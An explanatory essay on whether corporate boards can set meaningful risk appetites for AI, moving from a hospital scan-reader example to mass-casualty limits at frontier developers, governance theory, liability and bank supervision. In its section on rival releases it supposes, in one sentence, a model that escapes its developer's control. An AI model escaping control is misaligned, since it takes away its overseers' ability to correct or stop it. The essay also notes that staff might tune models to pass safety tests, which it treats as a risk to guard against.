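# Can corporate boards set a meaningful risk appetite for advanced AI?

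## What a risk appetite is, and what would make one meaningful

A risk appetite is the total amount of risk, and the types of risk, that a company's board of directors decides the company may take in pursuit of its aims. The board sets it out in a written risk appetite statement, which managers turn into rules for particular teams. The practice is most developed in banking, where supervisors pressed for it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but hospitals, universities and manufacturers write such statements too. Boards of companies that build or use artificial intelligence must now decide how much harm from AI systems, and of what kinds, they will accept. A board can set a numerical limit for everyday errors, but it is much less clear that it can set a binding limit for rare and very severe harm.

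### The board and the people it oversees

A board of directors is the small group that appoints and dismisses a company's chief executive, approves its strategy and answers to shareholders for its conduct, while managers do the daily work. Most US listed companies have eight to twelve directors and three or four board committees (Jones, 2025, *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*). The chief executive usually has a seat. Most of the other directors are independent, meaning that they have no job at the company and no significant business ties to it, so they can say no to the chief executive without risking their careers.

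Directors who are independent of a company are also further from its work. In a survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2024), directors of US public companies reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on board work, including travel and reading, or about six working weeks. Most directors also don't come from technical work. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) found that 16% of new directors had a background in technology or telecommunications. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that of the new independent directors at S&P 500 companies (500 large US firms) in 2026, 54% are retired and 37% are serving or former chief executives. The 2025 index also found that 61% of S&P 500 boards separate the roles of chair and chief executive, while at the other 39% one person leads both the company and the board that oversees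 it.

The full board meets rarely, so it delegates detailed work to committees of a few directors each. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditors, and some companies add a committee for risk, technology or safety. Committee members question staff at more length than the full board can, then report back. Even so, they spend a modest amount of time on this work. In another Spencer Stuart survey, 43% of public-company directors said audit committee work takes six or more hours a month.

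### Appetite, tolerance, limit and capacity

The standard definitions in finance come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Risk capacity is the most risk an institution could take on before it ran short of capital or cash, outgrew its own systems and expertise, or broke its obligations to customers and others. Risk appetite is the amount and types of risk the institution is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits are measurable ceilings that divide the appetite among business lines and categories of risk. A bank that could survive a loss of $10 billion might accept losses of up to $2 billion, and allow its trading desk $300 million of that.

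The Financial Stability Board leaves out a fourth common term, risk tolerance, because writers use it, "appetite" and "limits" with slightly different meanings. COSO, a committee sponsored by five US accounting and auditing associations, does define it. Its *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) describes appetite as broad and tolerance as the acceptable variation around one specific objective. For example, a lender may want loan losses of no more than 0.25% of its portfolio and expect significant remedial action if they pass 0.28%. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines tolerance more loosely, as a readiness to bear whatever risk remains after treatment, in a vocabulary that India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022). That describes an attitude, so nobody could check whether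 the tolerance had been exceeded. COSO's sense is more useful for AI because it makes a tolerance the acceptable range for one particular risk, beyond which someone must act.

The two bodies also differ over who decides. Rittenberg and Martens have management develop the appetite, with the board's "review and concurrence". The Financial Stability Board wants the board to approve the statement after working on it with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer. It observes that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards that merely "receive" or "note" it. It also tells supervisors to check the minutes for signs that the board approved the statement without scrutiny.

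Risk appetite statements vary widely in how much they commit anyone to. The *Risk Appetite Explained Guide* from Airmic, a British association of risk managers, includes among its samples "We have a low appetite for risk" and a promise to keep customer satisfaction at 95% or above. A single customer survey could show that a company had broken the satisfaction promise, but no event could prove that its appetite for risk wasn't low.

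### How risk information reaches the board

Directors who spend six weeks a year on a company depend on other people to tell them whether it is within its limits. Those people are usually organised under the three lines model, which is promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the operating teams, which deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise the operating teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and makes no management decisions. The IIA replaced its earlier paper with a new statement in July 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that it kept the core structure.

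Each line has its own route to the board. Information from the operating teams mostly reaches the board through the chief executive. The chief risk officer is also part of management but may report directly to the board as well, and the law sometimes requires this in regulated financial firms. The head of internal audit has the most independent route because the board hires and fires that person and meets them without managers present.

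The private meeting matters because part-time directors otherwise rely heavily on what executives tell them and need an independent ally inside the company, as Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Schuett also collects criticisms of the three lines model, including that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them, and that several layers of checking can leave everyone assuming someone else is responsible. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The model is a sensible plan for where information should flow, but an organisation chart that follows it is weak evidence that information actually flows that way.

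### A worked example: a hospital group's scan reader

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool to read scans, and 100 of every 10,000 scans show disease (all figures here are illustrative). The board writes in its risk appetite statement, "We have a low appetite for missed disease, and we accept some unnecessary follow-up tests to avoid it." A radiology manager cannot tell from this how many missed cases are acceptable, so the board adds a tolerance: the tool may miss at most 5 of every 100 cases of disease, with a warning level at 3. Management makes this the limit for each radiology department, which checks its results against the limit on every batch of 10,000 scans. The group's risk capacity is the higher level of missed disease at which negligence claims would exhaust its insurance or a regulator would close the service.

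Measuring performance against the limit takes extra work because the department needs evidence from outside the tool. The tool scores each scan and flags those above a cut-off for a radiologist to examine. A missed case is a diseased scan that scored below the cut-off, so it sits among thousands of cleared scans and looks like the rest. To count missed cases, the department needs second readings by radiologists or later diagnoses in patients whom the tool had cleared.

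Even if the department counts every miss correctly, the result is noisy because 100 cases is a small sample. A tool with a true miss rate of 3% will, by chance, miss six or more cases in about one batch in twelve, while a tool with a true miss rate of 8%, well over the limit, will miss five or fewer in nearly one batch in five. The department can reduce the noise by pooling batches or by running the tool on a large archive of old scans with confirmed diagnoses.

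Each quarter, the risk function puts the results on one page for the board's quality committee. GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, gives a fictitious example of such a page for staff turnover. It plots six years of results against a lower and an upper threshold, marks the trend and a past breach, and includes a comment from the risk manager. The hospital's version would show misses per 100 cases, with thresholds at 3 and 5. Internal audit periodically re-reads a sample of cleared scans to check that the departments count honestly.

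Now suppose one department reports two misses, then four, then six. Four misses cross the warning level, so the medical director investigates and orders extra second readings, and the committee hears of it at its next meeting. Six misses exceed the limit, so the medical director switches the tool off that day, radiologists go back to reading every scan themselves, and the chief risk officer informs the committee. The sixth miss may have been bad luck, but the board decided in advance to put patients' safety first in such cases, so its ten part-time directors don't have to meet to debate it again. The tool goes back into use only when the committee agrees.

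If the board demands fewer misses, the department can lower the cut-off so that the tool catches more disease, but the tool will then also flag more healthy people.

| Cut-off | Missed cases, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 healthy scans | Added false alarms per added case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 495 | – |
| Middle | 3 | 990 | about 250 |
| Low | 1 | 2,970 | 990 |

Each false alarm means that a healthy person gets a worrying call, another scan and perhaps a biopsy, and takes up a radiologist's time that a sick patient needed. A better tool would improve every row of the table, but someone would still have to pick a row. If the board thinks one missed case is as bad as 100 false alarms, the high cut-off does the least harm overall. If it thinks one missed case is as bad as 500, the middle cut-off does the least harm, and if 2,000, the low one does. Engineers can fill in the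 table, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, because that is a judgement about how much weight to give different people's suffering. Petro's *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews* likewise tells company directors that decisions about AI accuracy in health care are choices for the board, even though they look technical.

The table also shows a gap in the board's limit. A tool that flags every scan misses nothing, so a department could meet the limit with a useless tool. The board also needs a limit on false alarms.

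### Four conditions

Four conditions can serve as a working test of whether a risk appetite is meaningful. They combine the elements of the Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles, though the Board does not list them in this form.

- The board states the appetite precisely. Two people with the same facts should agree on whether the company is inside it. The Financial Stability Board wants "clear boundaries", and limits that are not too complicated, ambiguous or subjective.
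- Someone can measure the risk against it. Where numbers fail, the Financial Stability Board still expects a qualitative assessment that can show whether the company has crossed the line.
- Reliable reports reach the board. The chief risk officer reports regularly on actual risk against the appetite, and an independent assessor checks the system. In some jurisdictions directors also have a legal duty of oversight, which obliges them to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings.
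- The company enforces it. The board makes sure that action follows a breach, and that pay does not reward people for ignoring the limits.

The principles address banks and other financial firms, whose supervisors can inspect how they apply them. AI companies have no equivalent tradition, so the test holds them to conditions they did not agree to. It is still fair, because a limit that fails any one of the conditions does not constrain anybody, whatever the industry.

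The hospital group's limit does well on all four, once it has the second ceiling and enough cases to reduce the noise. It helps that the group, like most companies, only uses AI rather than developing it. Such companies buy a system for a known purpose, can count its errors in their own work, and can stop using it. Their weak point is the supplier. The hospital cannot see how the vendor trained the tool, and an update could change all its scores overnight. This is a good reason to extend the appetite to outside suppliers, as the Financial Stability Board does.

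The boards of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have the hardest task because they must set limits for systems that huge numbers of people use for purposes the company did not choose. Some large technology companies both train models and use them in their own business, so they need limits for each activity.

### The hard case: severe harm

Suppose a frontier developer's board adopts the statement "No model of ours will contribute to mass casualties." This sounds far stricter than the hospital's limit of five missed cases in every hundred.

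It is less precise, though. It leaves open how many deaths count, whether a model contributes if it explains textbook chemistry to someone who later poisons a water supply, and whether the limit covers a copy that thieves steal and strip of its safeguards. The implied zero is also a problem, because no test can show that the chance of disaster is zero. Taken literally, the statement forbids the release of any capable model. If the company releases one anyway, it has accepted some probability of mass death that the board never stated. A precise version would be something like "no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of an event that kills over 1,000 people". Rittenberg and Martens quote a sample statement in this form, which sets a maximum probability of losing more than a given sum, though it is easier for a board to sign such a statement when the loss is in dollars.

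The comparison with the hospital fails on measurement. The hospital sees 100 cases of disease in every batch. With luck, the developer never sees a mass-casualty event, but the absence of events is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, the chance of *n* clean years in a row, meaning years without a disaster, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the conventional 95% confidence level, we can rule out any *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely, which is roughly any *p* above 3/*n*. After ten clean years, we can therefore rule out only an annual risk above about 26%. To support a claim that the annual risk is no more than one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean years with models that never changed.

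The developer has to measure something else, most obviously what a model can do in tests, such as whether it helps a novice plan a biological attack. Frontier developers do this in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which abilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. The Financial Stability Board would allow this in principle, since it accepts qualitative measures for risks that are hard to quantify. But a test of ability doesn't give the probability of deaths, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, what else they would need and how well the safeguards hold. The board relies on expert judgement for all of these.

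Reports on mass-casualty risk from AI are also harder to trust, because a mistaken one looks the same as a sound one until a disaster happens. When a radiology department undercounts its misses, by contrast, some of those patients come back ill and the error surfaces. The people who best understand the tests may also be the ones who built the model and want to release it. Internal audit could help only if its staff could judge the tests themselves.

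Enforcing a limit is also harder for the developer than for the hospital. The hospital can wait for the sixth missed case, switch the tool off and prevent the seventh. For the developer, the first breach is the catastrophe. Switching the model off afterwards saves none of the victims, and the company can't do even that if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy). The board must therefore act at the warning stage, on contested evidence, and accept immediate delays in revenue and lost ground to competitors for a benefit that nobody will ever observe. Risk capacity gives little guidance either, because a company gauges it by its own resources and obligations, while most of the victims would be outsiders whom it could never compensate.

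A board can still write something better than the slogan. It could resolve that the company will not release a model if outside testers find that people without scientific training complete more than a stated share of a set of laboratory planning tasks with its help. The testers would send their results straight to a board committee, which would have to approve any release. This rule is precise and measurable, the results bypass the people who want to release the model, and the company can enforce it before anyone is hurt. But neither the rule nor any test result can establish whether the stated share corresponds to an acceptable risk of mass death.

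## The theoretical case for and against boards as setters of risk limits

A limit on what laboratory work a model may help amateurs do is effective only if the directors learn the real test results and are willing to lose money rather than ignore them. Economic theory gives reasons to doubt both conditions. Some critics also doubt that a company can have a single appetite for risk, or that its board has the right to accept risk on behalf of everyone else. Most of these arguments predate advanced AI and apply to any company, but they are much stronger for a frontier developer than for a hospital group.

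### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they depend on the chief executive for the information they need to do both jobs. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models what happens when the two jobs conflict.

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. Independent directors monitor more intensively.
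2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns something relevant, and with probability *c* the directors do not. So *c* measures the information asymmetry, the gap between what managers know and what the directors who oversee them know. The chief executive decides whether to tell them.
3. The directors study the matter themselves and choose how hard to monitor. With probability *π* they succeed and impose the project they prefer.
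4. With probability 1 − *π* the chief executive keeps the choice and the directors only advise. Their advice is better if they know what the chief executive knows.

A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but makes it easier for the directors to take over the decision. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the chief executive values control of the decision at 10 and good advice, which requires sharing information, at 2. With a friendly board, sharing raises the chance of a takeover from 5% to 10%, but the chief executive's expected payoff still rises from 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to 0.90 × 12 = 10.8, so the chief executive is better off sharing. With a strict board, sharing raises the chance from 30% to 50% and lowers the expected payoff from 7 to 6, so the chief executive is better off withholding information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders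 can gain by electing a friendlier board, and that rules requiring more independence can leave them worse off.

A board that can halt a release is a strict monitor. Suppose early tests give ambiguous evidence that a new model helps amateurs more than its predecessor did. The directors might have useful advice about what to test next, but they might also order a halt that costs months of revenue. If the chief executive waits for a clearer result before telling them, the board loses time between the first warning and any harm, which is when a limit on severe harm has to work.

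The usual answer is to give directors their own sources of information. An auditor or chief risk officer who reports directly to the board lowers *c*, and when *c* is close to zero, the chief executive can withhold little. Adams and Ferreira allow for something similar. In countries where one board advises and another monitors, the chief executive can share information with the advisers without giving it to the monitors. An audit committee achieves some of that separation within a single board.

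A precise limit also weakens one of the model's assumptions. Adams and Ferreira assume that directors can't use a contract to punish a chief executive for withholding information, since part-time directors may not know what information they need. A board that has set a limit on laboratory-task results knows which number to expect and when, and can ask why it hasn't arrived. The limit doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to list. Independent channels have a weakness too. Schuett's list of criticisms of the three lines model includes the worry that risk specialists see only what the operating teams show them, so an engineer may weigh what to tell the chief risk officer just as the chief executive weighs what to tell the board.

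### When a ceiling beats both control and trust

The friendly-boards model explains why directors may know too little. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2008) models who should decide in that case. A company chooses the scale of a project, which for a frontier developer might be how widely to release a model. The most profitable scale is *a* + *p*. Managers know *a* from their daily work, while directors can learn *p*, perhaps something about the wider market, with effort. Profit falls by the square of the distance between the chosen scale and the most profitable one. Managers prefer larger projects, so they would choose *a* + *p* + *b*, where *b* is their bias.

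If directors believed exact reports of *a*, managers would inflate them, so managers can credibly report only a rough range. These ranges get vaguer as the bias grows. Suppose directors have not learned *p*, and *a* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. With a bias of 2, managers reveal only whether *a* is above or below 2, and with a bias of 5 they reveal nothing. The table shows the expected loss of profit, excluding the loss from not knowing *p*, which is the same in every row.

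| Who chooses the scale | Loss if bias is 2 | Loss if bias is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors, after hearing the managers' report | 7 | 12 |
| Managers, freely | 4 | 25 |
| Managers, under the best ceiling | 3.1 | 11.1 |

The first two rows follow Harris and Raviv's rule that uninformed directors should delegate only if the managers' knowledge matters more than their bias. The third row uses a result from a footnote in the 2005 draft of the paper, that directors with no private information do best to delegate under a ceiling that sometimes binds. Here the best ceiling is 12 − *b*, which is 10 with the small bias and 7 with the large one.

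Such a ceiling is effectively a risk limit. By setting one, directors who know far less than their managers can still do better than by either trusting them or overruling them. That is about as much support as theory gives to the idea of a risk appetite. But the directors need to know roughly how large the managers' bias is. If they think it is 2 when it is really 5, they will set the ceiling at 10 and the expected loss will be about 14, which is worse than ignoring the managers and picking the midpoint. A hospital board can learn from old scans how optimistic its radiology managers tend to be, but a frontier developer's board has no comparable record of its managers' judgements about mass-casualty risk.

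Harris and Raviv also find cases in which shareholders do better if insiders control the board. The clearest is when outsiders, if they had control, would always leave the decision to the insiders. In that case, the insiders' knowledge matters more than their bias, and over six times as much as anything the outsiders could learn. Insider control can also be best when the gap in knowledge is smaller. At a frontier developer, the gap is plausibly very wide, but the insiders' bias towards release may also be large, and nobody has measured either.

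A veto can be useful even to uninformed directors. Harris and Raviv describe experiments, published by Gillette and colleagues in 2003, in which uninformed outsiders could veto projects that insiders wanted. The average project lost money, but in the great majority of cases only the profitable ones went ahead. Harris and Raviv suspect that the outsiders would have approved everything if the average project had been profitable. If so, an uninformed board should start from a presumption against release, because it will veto nothing if it thinks most releases are fine.

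### Whose losses the directors count

Harris and Raviv judge every arrangement by profit, which is a poor measure when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose a frontier developer worth $1 trillion is considering a release that would earn shareholders $30 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only their investment. Their expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A board loyal to shareholders therefore approves the release, which on average earns them $20 billion and leaves society as a whole, shareholders included, $70 billion worse off.

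Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers harm on this scale, in which an AI system kills one million people. If we value each life at $10 million, a round figure close to those US agencies use, the loss comes to $10 trillion. Damages of that size would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance.

In the example, shareholders come out ahead if the chance of disaster is below 3%, but society comes out ahead only if it is below 0.3%. If the harm were $100 trillion, society's break-even point would fall to 0.03%, while the shareholders' would stay at 3%. A board loyal to shareholders therefore has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that just ruins the company from one a hundred times worse. This is a serious problem for limits on tail risk, the risk of rare outcomes with very large losses, because the worst of these outcomes are no worse for shareholders than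 the company's ruin.

Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this among the main reasons frontier firms underinvest in safety. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes the uncompensated risk as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

The example leaves out benefits to users, and if users would gain more than $70 billion, the release is good for society after all. It also leaves out shareholders' other investments. If shareholders hold $2 trillion of the assets that the disaster would destroy, their expected loss rises by $20 billion and they only break even. Directors, however, conventionally look after the value of their own company, not their shareholders' other holdings. Finally, the example leaves out smaller accidents. A company bears the full cost of accidents it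 can afford to pay for, and the safeguards it buys against those may also make the unaffordable ones less likely.

The example also assumes that the company pays damages up to its full value. It may pay less, because AI labs are so opaque that courts may struggle to establish who is liable, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the company has an even chance of escaping liability, the shareholders' expected loss drops to $5 billion. Insurance could in principle increase the money available for damages, and the premium would give the board a price for the risk. But AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers won't cover an extreme AI catastrophe because they have no stable history of losses from which to set a price, and a single event could exceed any one insurer's capital.

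The article in Oxford Law Blogs proposes that frontier developers jointly cover damages that one of them cannot pay. If the industry were worth $5 trillion, its expected loss from the release would be $50 billion, more than the $30 billion gain. The developer's own expected loss would still be only $10 billion, so its board would want to go ahead, but its competitors would have good reason to monitor its releases, which is part of the proposal's purpose.

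Another approach is to change what directors must care about. A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose, which directors must balance against shareholders' returns. In the example, outsiders bear $90 billion of expected harm that the company could never compensate. If directors count each dollar of that harm as *w* dollars, they approve the release only when 30 − 10 − 90*w* is above zero, which means *w* below about 0.22. A board that gave outsiders' losses even a quarter of the weight of shareholders' losses would refuse. But the charter leaves the choice of *w* to the directors, whom shareholders usually elect.

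OpenAI's directors have a duty to consider only safety in some decisions. Directors under such a duty would have to ignore the $30 billion. Taken literally, the duty rules out every release with any risk, since they would have nothing to weigh against the harm. In practice they would need a cut-off, and this release would be stopped if they set it at 0.1% but allowed if they set it at 2%. The duty removes a bad reason for choosing the higher figure, but the directors would still have to work out which figure is right.

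### Stopping alone

Even if directors do care about outsiders, holding back may not protect them, because a less careful rival may take the company's customers and cause the disaster instead. This objection holds only if the rival steps in because the company stopped, and if the rival's release is considerably more dangerous than the company's would have been.

Suppose a company's release carries a 1% risk. If the company holds back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will release a model with a 2% risk instead. Holding back then leaves a risk of 1.6%, so the company should release. If the chance of replacement is only 50% and the rival's model carries a 1.5% risk, holding back leaves a risk of 0.75%, so the company should hold back. Holding back increases the risk only if the chance of replacement multiplied by the rival's risk exceeds the company's own risk, which cannot happen if the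 two models are equally risky.

If the rival was going to release its model anyway, the company's release adds to the existing risk instead of replacing the rival's release. How much it adds depends on the type of danger. A second model that gives poisoners the same help as one already on sale may add very little, but a model that might escape its developer's control adds its own full risk, whatever others have released.

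A release can also create the rival that the board is worried about. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that a developer that reveals information about its model and training can help lagging labs catch up, though it also warns that a winner-take-all race may distort decisions in ways that ordinary externalities don't explain. A company that is a year ahead can halt for two months and still be ahead, and a public halt may persuade competitors or governments to act.

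The competition argument is sound when its conditions hold, but it is very easy to misuse. Every developer except the least careful one can truthfully point to a worse competitor, and the least careful one will probably claim to have one too. If all their boards accept the argument, none of their limits will hold. The estimates of how quickly a rival would step in, and how careless it would be, also tend to come from the managers who want to release. A board could protect itself by writing down the exception in advance, specifying what evidence would justify it, and choosing someone outside the product team to supply that evidence. A hospital group hardly has this problem, since switching off a scan reader sends few patients to a more dangerous hospital.

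### Can an organisation have one appetite?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a company's risks together under one framework that reports to the board. In principle, the board sets an acceptable level of risk and managers adjust their controls when risk drifts away from it, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, argues that the security ERM offers is limited at best and illusory at worst.

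Power objects that a company has no single risk appetite to write down. Salespeople and auditors want different amounts of risk, and in practice a company's limits come out of continual bargaining among such groups. Power would have companies manage that bargaining openly, as a process of "risk appetizing", instead of treating one figure as the answer. Power also objects that enterprise risk management, because it grew out of accounting controls, generates documents that auditors can check. Completing them is hard work and makes people feel safe, and Power calls the result "a defence against anxiety" (quoted in Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, 2012). Finally, a framework that covers only one company misses risks that run between companies. If fifty hospital groups use the same scan reader, one bad update harms patients in all of them at once, a risk that no single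 board's appetite covers.

Bankers' experience gives Power some support. When large banks adopted formal risk appetite statements, many for the first time, discussions in a bank governance network revealed "an enduring lack of clarity" about what the frameworks were for, BGLN (2013) told the Financial Stability Board.

The best argument for having boards set risk limits is that writing a limit down forces people to disagree openly. Mikes, in *From Risk Appetite to ValueS at Risk*, describes how Rob Quail, then a risk manager at the Canadian electricity company Hydro One, had the board and executives rate each company objective from 1 (non-negotiable) to 5 (negotiable). Safety and relations with employees got a 1, while revenue growth, shareholder return and technical innovation could give way. New smart meters were about to make the meter readers redundant, so the ranking committed the board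 to paying for their retraining, reassignment or retirement. Quail then used surveys and conversations with staff at all levels to find out which objectives won in practice. In the example Mikes gives, managers were putting shareholder return ahead of employees, the reverse of the board's ranking, and nobody could have pointed to that gap if the ranking had not been written down.

Quail and Power disagree less than they seem to. Quail also thought that no single statement could express a company's appetite, and that a fixed number is rarely suitable. Power later found a use for limits. *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations* (Power, Ashby and Palermo, 2013) drew on a study of sixteen organisations and meetings with more than sixty people. It defines a reckless organisation as one that breaks its own authorised limits, not one that takes large risks, which presupposes that someone has set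 those limits.

So the critique is strong against a single figure for the whole company but much weaker against a limit on one specific hazard, such as missed cases of disease or help with planning a biological attack. Hydro One's method also has a flaw. An electricity company that calls safety "non-negotiable" still sends crews to repair power lines, so it accepts some risk of death without stating how much. The developer with the slogan about mass casualties also left its accepted risk unstated.

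Precise limits can also change behaviour in unwelcome ways. *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu, 2019) draws on the theory that people who feel safer take new risks to compensate, and argues that limits may push managers into hidden risks or into testing the edges of what is allowed. At an AI company, staff might adjust a model until it scores just under the limit on the listed tests, without making it any less dangerous. The paper still regards risk appetite as a valuable tool. Its argument is a reason to change the tests often and keep some secret from the people who train the model.

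### Accepting risk on behalf of outsiders

Even a board with perfect information, concern for the public and a precise limit that it enforces would still be about ten people, mostly chosen by shareholders, deciding what chance of death everyone else should run. Many people believe that imposing a serious risk on others is acceptable only if they agree to it, have a say in it through some public process, or can expect compensation. Most people a frontier model might harm have no vote in the company and no contract with it. Compensation also fails in the worst cases because, as Noema observes, nobody would be left to sue over human extinction.

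Strictly requiring consent from everyone a company puts at risk would forbid many activities that society accepts. Airlines and chemical plants impose risks on people who live under flight paths or near the plants without asking each of them. We generally accept this because the law sets a maximum level of risk and the people exposed can vote to change it. A company's board decides only how far below that maximum to stay. The objection that AI boards impose risks without consent is strongest where no legal maximum exists, which is one reason for proposals that regulators set the risk thresholds themselves.

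Legal scholars disagree about whether courts could set limits on AI risk instead of boards. Weil favours liability because it makes developers pay for the risks they create. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, accept that the threat of damages can improve safety, but they would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Their case is stronger on the narrow question of legitimacy, because damages compensate people after the event without giving them a say beforehand. LawAI adds that some harms, such as interference in elections, are unlikely to lead to a successful claim.

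The legitimacy argument counts against a board that accepts risk for other people, but a board doesn't need permission to be more careful than the law requires. People who would have benefited from a cancelled release do lose out, but they rarely have a right to make a company sell them a product. So even someone who thinks directors shouldn't decide what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable can want them to set and enforce limits until a public body does.

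### Predictions, and the quantities the models leave open

Several of these arguments make testable predictions. If Adams and Ferreira are right, managers should tell the board less after a company appoints stricter directors without giving them their own sources of information. If limited liability drives decisions, companies whose worst accident would cost more than they are worth should set looser limits than companies that could pay, and public benefit corporations should sometimes refuse releases that ordinary competitors make. If boards believe the competition argument, we should see them relax their limits soon after a rival's launch. If Power is right, some companies with flawless risk paperwork should fail for reasons the paperwork doesn't mention.

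The right answer depends on numbers the models don't supply, namely how often only the chief executive has the relevant information, how biased managers are, how much weight directors give to strangers and how likely a rival is to step in. Statistics on real boards can help with some of these, but Harris and Raviv warn that they can be misread. Earlier researchers had found that companies with larger boards earn less, and some concluded that large boards work badly. In Harris and Raviv's model, the same pattern appears even though board size does no harm, because a business that is hard to judge needs more outside expertise and also loses more profit to mistakes. Comparing companies with and without a risk appetite statement may mislead in the same way, since a company may write one when its risks have begun to frighten its directors.

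## Bank supervision records: formal risk appetites and how they failed

Banks provide the most detailed evidence of how board-set risk appetites work in practice. When a large bank collapses or takes a huge loss, official investigators often publish what the limits were, who knew of the breaches and what those people did next. In the best-documented cases, the bank had a precise limit and measured its risk against it, but managers ignored the limit, raised it or changed how they measured the risk.

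### Why supervisors asked for written appetites

In late 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of banking supervisors from seven countries, asked twenty large financial firms to grade their own risk management against published recommendations. All twenty gave themselves full marks on three governance topics: roles and responsibilities, policies, and internal coordination. The supervisors thought the grades were too generous, as they reported in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). Some firms had given themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned. Most could offer little evidence that their boards helped to set the risk appetite or knew how the firm's actual risk compared with it, and several admitted that they had taken different risks from the ones their boards thought they were taking.

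The supervisors also found that risk appetite statements often didn't specify what the firm would do after a breach. Pay made this worse because many firms had set their bonus pools as a simple percentage of revenue, so a trader who brought in more revenue by taking more risk was paid more, whatever the appetite statement required. One firm discovered it had over 150 separate pay plans.

A year later, the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed directors and executives at fourteen institutions and reported the results in *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010). Most institutions now had a risk appetite statement, but more than half said they had had it for a year or less. Only a few boards were trying to change the information management gave them. Typically, a few committee members understood the firm's risks while their colleagues could not follow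 the discussion, a pattern the supervisors called "two-speed boards".

Some firms said their risk appetite had shaped their decisions. One left a profitable business that it didn't understand well, because it had a rule that the board and senior managers must understand every risk the firm took. That business later caused large losses at other firms. Another firm halved its stock of subprime mortgage assets before the crisis. These accounts came from the firms themselves. Other firms, mostly those with less developed frameworks, couldn't name any decision that their risk appetite had changed.

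In February 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a peer review of progress since the financial crisis. Its announcement listed the weaknesses the crisis had exposed in boards, firm-wide risk management and the independent assessment of both (FSB, 2013). The review found that, five years after the crisis, "very few firms" could give clear examples of using their risk appetite in strategic decisions (quoted in Investment Executive, *FSB calls for stronger risk governance*). It also asked for common guidance on what a good risk appetite framework contains, which became the principles of November 2013.

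### What the principles ask, and of whom

The 2013 principles give the board and each senior executive duties when risk exceeds a limit. The heads of business lines must promptly report breaches to the chief risk officer and not interfere with the officer's work. The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently and promptly tells the board and the chief executive of any material breach that could push the bank outside its risk appetite. The chief executive must act in time to reduce the risk and have a policy for notifying both the board and the supervisor of serious breaches. The board discusses breaches, checks that action follows and holds the chief executive accountable for the whole system.

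Two other Financial Stability Board provisions mattered in later scandals. One makes the chief risk officer responsible for the integrity of the techniques that measure risk, as well as for the results. The other allows a business line to have a higher limit only if the bank as a whole stays within its appetite, for example by shrinking another business or raising more capital. If the bank raises the limit without making such a change, it has decided to take more risk overall.

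The Financial Stability Board cannot compel any bank to do this, so national regulators had to put similar demands into their own rules. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted its "heightened standards" in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They call for a written risk appetite statement with qualitative parts and quantitative limits, and for the board or its risk committee to approve it at least once a year. The bank must sort breaches by severity, set rules for when to tell the board and the OCC, and describe in writing how it will resolve each breach. The standards are formally guidelines, but they have legal force. The OCC can require a bank that falls short to submit a corrective plan, and can issue an enforceable order if the bank fails to submit the plan or carry it out.

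Britain went further in making individuals responsible. In a 2016 supervisory statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asked boards to own a measurable risk appetite and use it actively to control risk. Under a separate regime that began that year, the regulator must approve a bank's chief risk officer and the chair of its board risk committee, among others, and can fine or ban them for failures in their areas.

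### The US rules at the end of 2026

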